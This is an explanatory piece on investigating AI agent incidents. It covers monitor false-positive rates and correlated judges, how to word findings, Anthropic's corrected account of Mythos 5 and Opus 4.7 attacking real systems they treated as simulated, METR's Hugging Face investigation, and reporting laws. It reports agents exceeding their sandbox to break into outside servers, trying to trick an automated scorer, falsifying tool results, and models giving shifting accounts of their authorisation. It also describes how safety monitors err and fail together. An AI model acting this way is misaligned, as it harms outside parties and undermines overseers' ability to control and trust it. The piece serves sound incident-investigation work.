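To find out which row applies, investigators can run both judges on transcripts they know are harmless. The first judge would wrongly flag about 40 of 1,000 such transcripts. If the second judge also flagged 20 of those 40, an estimated half of the first judge's errors would be shared, with a 95% confidence interval of 34% to 66%. Investigators also need to run a similar test on known attacks.

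Disagreement between the judges is also evidence. In the partly shared case, the first judge flags and the second clears 8% of attacks and 2% of harmless runs. The combined ratio is therefore 4, and reporting only the flag would overstate the evidence fivefold.

Judges from different developers can make the same error if they are given the same misleading text. For example, Mythos 5's reasoning could have led several monitors to conclude that the internet was simulated. Questioning the same model repeatedly has a similar weakness. Anthropic notes that collecting more answers from the same points in a transcript would barely improve its precision, because those answers are highly correlated.

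Several monitors can also agree for a reason unrelated to the disputed act. Anthropic tested three cyber classifiers on the transcripts of its first three incidents. All three classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. They would presumably also have triggered on a run that stayed inside the exercise. If so, their agreement is about equally likely whether or not the model attacked a real company, which means a likelihood ratio of about 1. A network log would add much more evidence on that question than a fourth classifier.

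If the developer has deleted the transcript, investigators can't run another judge on it and have only the verdicts already on file. In the example, the chance of an attack is only 29% even after two independent flags. Investigators could then report that two monitors flagged the run, give the monitors' error rates, and explain that they could not establish what the agent did.

### The same finding, written badly and well

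This example continues the invented case of run 48213, which a developer's judge flagged on 8 July. Assume that the judge has a false positive rate of 4%. A bad finding might read:

> Our monitoring confirmed with 96% certainty that the agent knowingly stole customer data from an outside company on 8 July.

A reader can't check this finding because it doesn't identify the run or the steps. The 96% apparently comes from subtracting the false positive rate from 100%, which is the prosecutor's fallacy. The sentence gives no evidence for "knowingly", which is a claim about the agent's state of mind. It also assumes that the files contained customer data.

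A better version would be longer:

> Between 13:58 and 14:02 UTC on 8 July 2026, the agent in run 48213 used another person's password to download 14 files from an outside company's server. The commands are at steps 187 to 203 of the transcript. The company's server log, which the agent could not edit, records the same 14 downloads. Version 3 of the network use policy did not allow the agent to contact that server. Two people read the passage separately, without knowing the monitor's rating, and gave the same account of it. The company told investigators that it had not authorised a test. The investigators consider the downloads proven to the civil standard by a wide margin. Nobody has opened the files yet, so it is unknown whether they contain customer data. The investigators make no finding on whether the agent understood that the password belonged to someone else. A monitor's flag led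 them to the run, but the finding does not depend on that flag.

Someone who disagrees with this version can ask for the server log, produce an authorisation or argue that the policy meant something else.

### What an agent did and why

Transcripts and logs can establish that an agent downloaded a file. Evidence of why it did so is less direct and comes mostly from the model's chain of thought, which may be incomplete or misleading. A report should therefore put acts and motives in separate findings, each with its own level of confidence. If the finding about motive turns out to be wrong, the finding about the act can still stand.

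For example, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the goal of the attack on Hugging Face was to steal test solutions. METR later concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in learning how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

METR has much weaker evidence for this than for the attack. An analysis agent labelled the motives expressed by 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour, and could give each agent several labels. It found that 97 expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to choose a primary motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%.

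Most of the agents expressed both motives, so the ranking depends on an AI's judgement, which METR did not have time to check in detail. METR also acknowledges that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Agents that joined in the same hour may not be typical of all 700. The scorer was probably an important motive for most of the 100, but the evidence that it was the main one is weak.

### Anthropic's revised account of what its models believed

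Anthropic had to publicly correct a finding about motive. In its July post, Anthropic called its first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs an evaluation.) According to the post, the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were simulations, because their prompts had told them there was no internet access.

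In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said it believed. Its first analysis was limited because it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It now attributed the incidents to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way favours continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

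Researchers got the most useful new evidence by editing the evidence in a transcript and then letting the model continue. Similar re-runs tested how Mythos 5 responded to a reminder of what its task allowed. If a model acts on its belief that a system is simulated, convincing it that the system is real should change what it does.

| Model | What researchers changed | What happened in the re-runs |
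|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real, just before it settled on the PyPI plan | It noted that the target might be real in 88% of re-runs, up from about 11%, but still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by its original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% |
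| Research model | Nothing, starting where it had originally stopped | It stopped within ten actions in 5.5% |
| Research model | Made the company look fictional | It never stopped |
| Research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real | It always stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a domain record showing an established business | It acted against the company in about 67%, compared with 69% before |
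| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner stating that access was not permitted | It acted in about 23%, almost always only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note prohibiting access | It never acted |

Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the attack in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the attack, the model had clearly made that judgement in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the evidence when it saw it without the rest of the run.

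The first result in the table is weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that Mythos 5 did not care whether its targets were real. A model can mention that a target might be real and still think it unlikely. When Anthropic asked directly whether the model's actions might affect real people or systems, the added signs raised the share of answers that accepted this only from 10% to 17%, and the error bars overlap. The model mostly stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. The added signs may not have changed its belief much, which would explain why its behaviour stayed the same.

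It would therefore be an overstatement to say that Mythos 5 knew the internet was real, and Anthropic does not claim this. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. The finding of recklessness is easier to defend, because the model had considered that the attack might be real but never systematically tested whether it was.

The re-runs also weakened a reassuring part of the July post. Anthropic had given the research model credit for stopping once it recognised a real company, and had suggested that more advanced models might respond better. A 5.5% rate suggests that this stop was partly luck, though the model might still have stopped later. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 200 actions about 68% of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic does not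 know which case is closer to the truth.

Asking a model to explain itself is even less reliable than re-running it. When researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised to access the company's system, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had authorised it and whether the authorisation covered a real company's live system, it always conceded that its actions were not permitted. An investigator could therefore get either answer by choosing the question. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when told that operators would not read them, and in 13% otherwise.

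Re-runs have their own problems. Each starts after the model has already done questionable things, which may make it more likely to continue. In the longer re-runs, another Claude model invented the replies from outside systems. Anthropic also trusts re-run results less than the chain of thought and the follow-up answers, because researchers have less experience interpreting them. But re-runs avoid the weakness of the July finding, which depended on the model's account of itself.

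### Access and independence

Anthropic corrected its own account, but outsiders could not have done so without the transcripts and the ability to run the models. In July, after OpenAI's disclosure, METR published a proposal on the access independent investigators should have, according to The Decoder. OpenAI gave METR considerably less access than the proposal calls for.

| | METR's proposal | METR at OpenAI | METR's agreement with Anthropic |
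|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300, nearly all from 7 July or later | Wide-ranging, including other periods |
| Models | Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model | Sampling access was under discussion in July |
| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers, in some depth | Employees can share confidential information |
| Training data | Search it with classifiers | Training causes out of scope | Not specified in Anthropic's summary |
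| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises | Eight weeks, with an option to extend |

OpenAI also had a good deal of control over the investigation. It set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and METR agreed to answer seven questions, one of which OpenAI requested. The scope excluded whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR could describe the scope and terms in general. METR took no payment, although it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits for its analysis.

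Critics argued that nobody should call this independent. A company that chooses the dates, edits the report and decides whether to invite the investigators back has a lot of influence, even if it changes none of the findings. One critic wanted investigators to have the kind of access that US air-crash investigators have, and laws to require it if companies would not agree.

METR had already conceded part of this in a footnote to its report. It wrote that its awareness of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction. It still stood by its substantive conclusions, and argued that bringing in outsiders early was very valuable and set a good precedent.

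The report contains plenty that was unwelcome to OpenAI, including the falsified transcripts, so it was hardly a whitewash. The terms are more likely to have kept questions out of the report than to have put false answers into it. But readers can't tell which passages METR would have written more sharply if it had not needed to protect its relationship with OpenAI.

METR's other recent work shows how much these terms vary. Anthropic could veto or redact METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It redacted nothing, and the reviewers expected different terms in future. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.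 Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's disclosure warned readers how much they were taking on trust, but they still couldn't check the conclusions.

The agreement on Anthropic's four incidents looks better, especially because it gives METR more time and lets employees speak about confidential matters. No published report has yet shown that the agreement works in practice. A list of METR's updates up to 5 November includes nothing on those incidents, although the list also omits some of METR's other work.

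### Preliminary findings and reporting deadlines

Some laws require developers to report an incident long before an investigation like this could finish. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours.

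According to the governor's office, New York's deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident occurred. A single monitor flag would probably not count as a determination. But a developer that left serious flags unread could have trouble explaining why its determination took so long, and the alert log would record when each flag arrived.

California's definition of a reportable incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the attack on Hugging Face might fall outside it. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Whether a company has to report can therefore depend on a finding about deception, which is one of the hardest findings to make within 15 days.

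The Hugging Face investigation illustrates what an early report would miss. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July, so a 15-day deadline would have expired on 4 August. By then, METR had written one draft, in which it warned that it could not draw confident conclusions. It had not yet discovered that agents had falsified tool results. It also thought that "PHASEONE" was a phase of one of the agents' projects. It learned only on its third visit that PHASEONE was an agent, which went on to coordinate hundreds of others.

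An early report can still be useful if it labels each claim separately. Anthropic did not do this in July. It wrote near the top of its post that the whole account reflected its "current understanding" and that it would update any details that changed. That was true, but readers could not tell that the description of the break-ins was much more secure than the explanation of what the models believed. For the invented run 48213, a 72-hour report could divide its claims like this:

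- Established: the agent downloaded 14 files from an outside server. The transcript and the server's log both record this.
- Provisional: no other run was involved. Investigators have searched 40% of that week's runs and expect to finish by 20 July.
- Not yet examined: why the agent did it, and whether the files contained customer data.

A motive normally belongs in the last group until someone has tested it, even if the agent's reasoning seems to explain everything.

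Corrections should state the old claim as well as the new one, so that people who quoted the first version can see what changed. Anthropic did this on 10 September. It had written that PyPI removed the malicious package after about 90 minutes and that the research model had broken into several neighbouring systems. In fact, PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, and the model had broken into one system.
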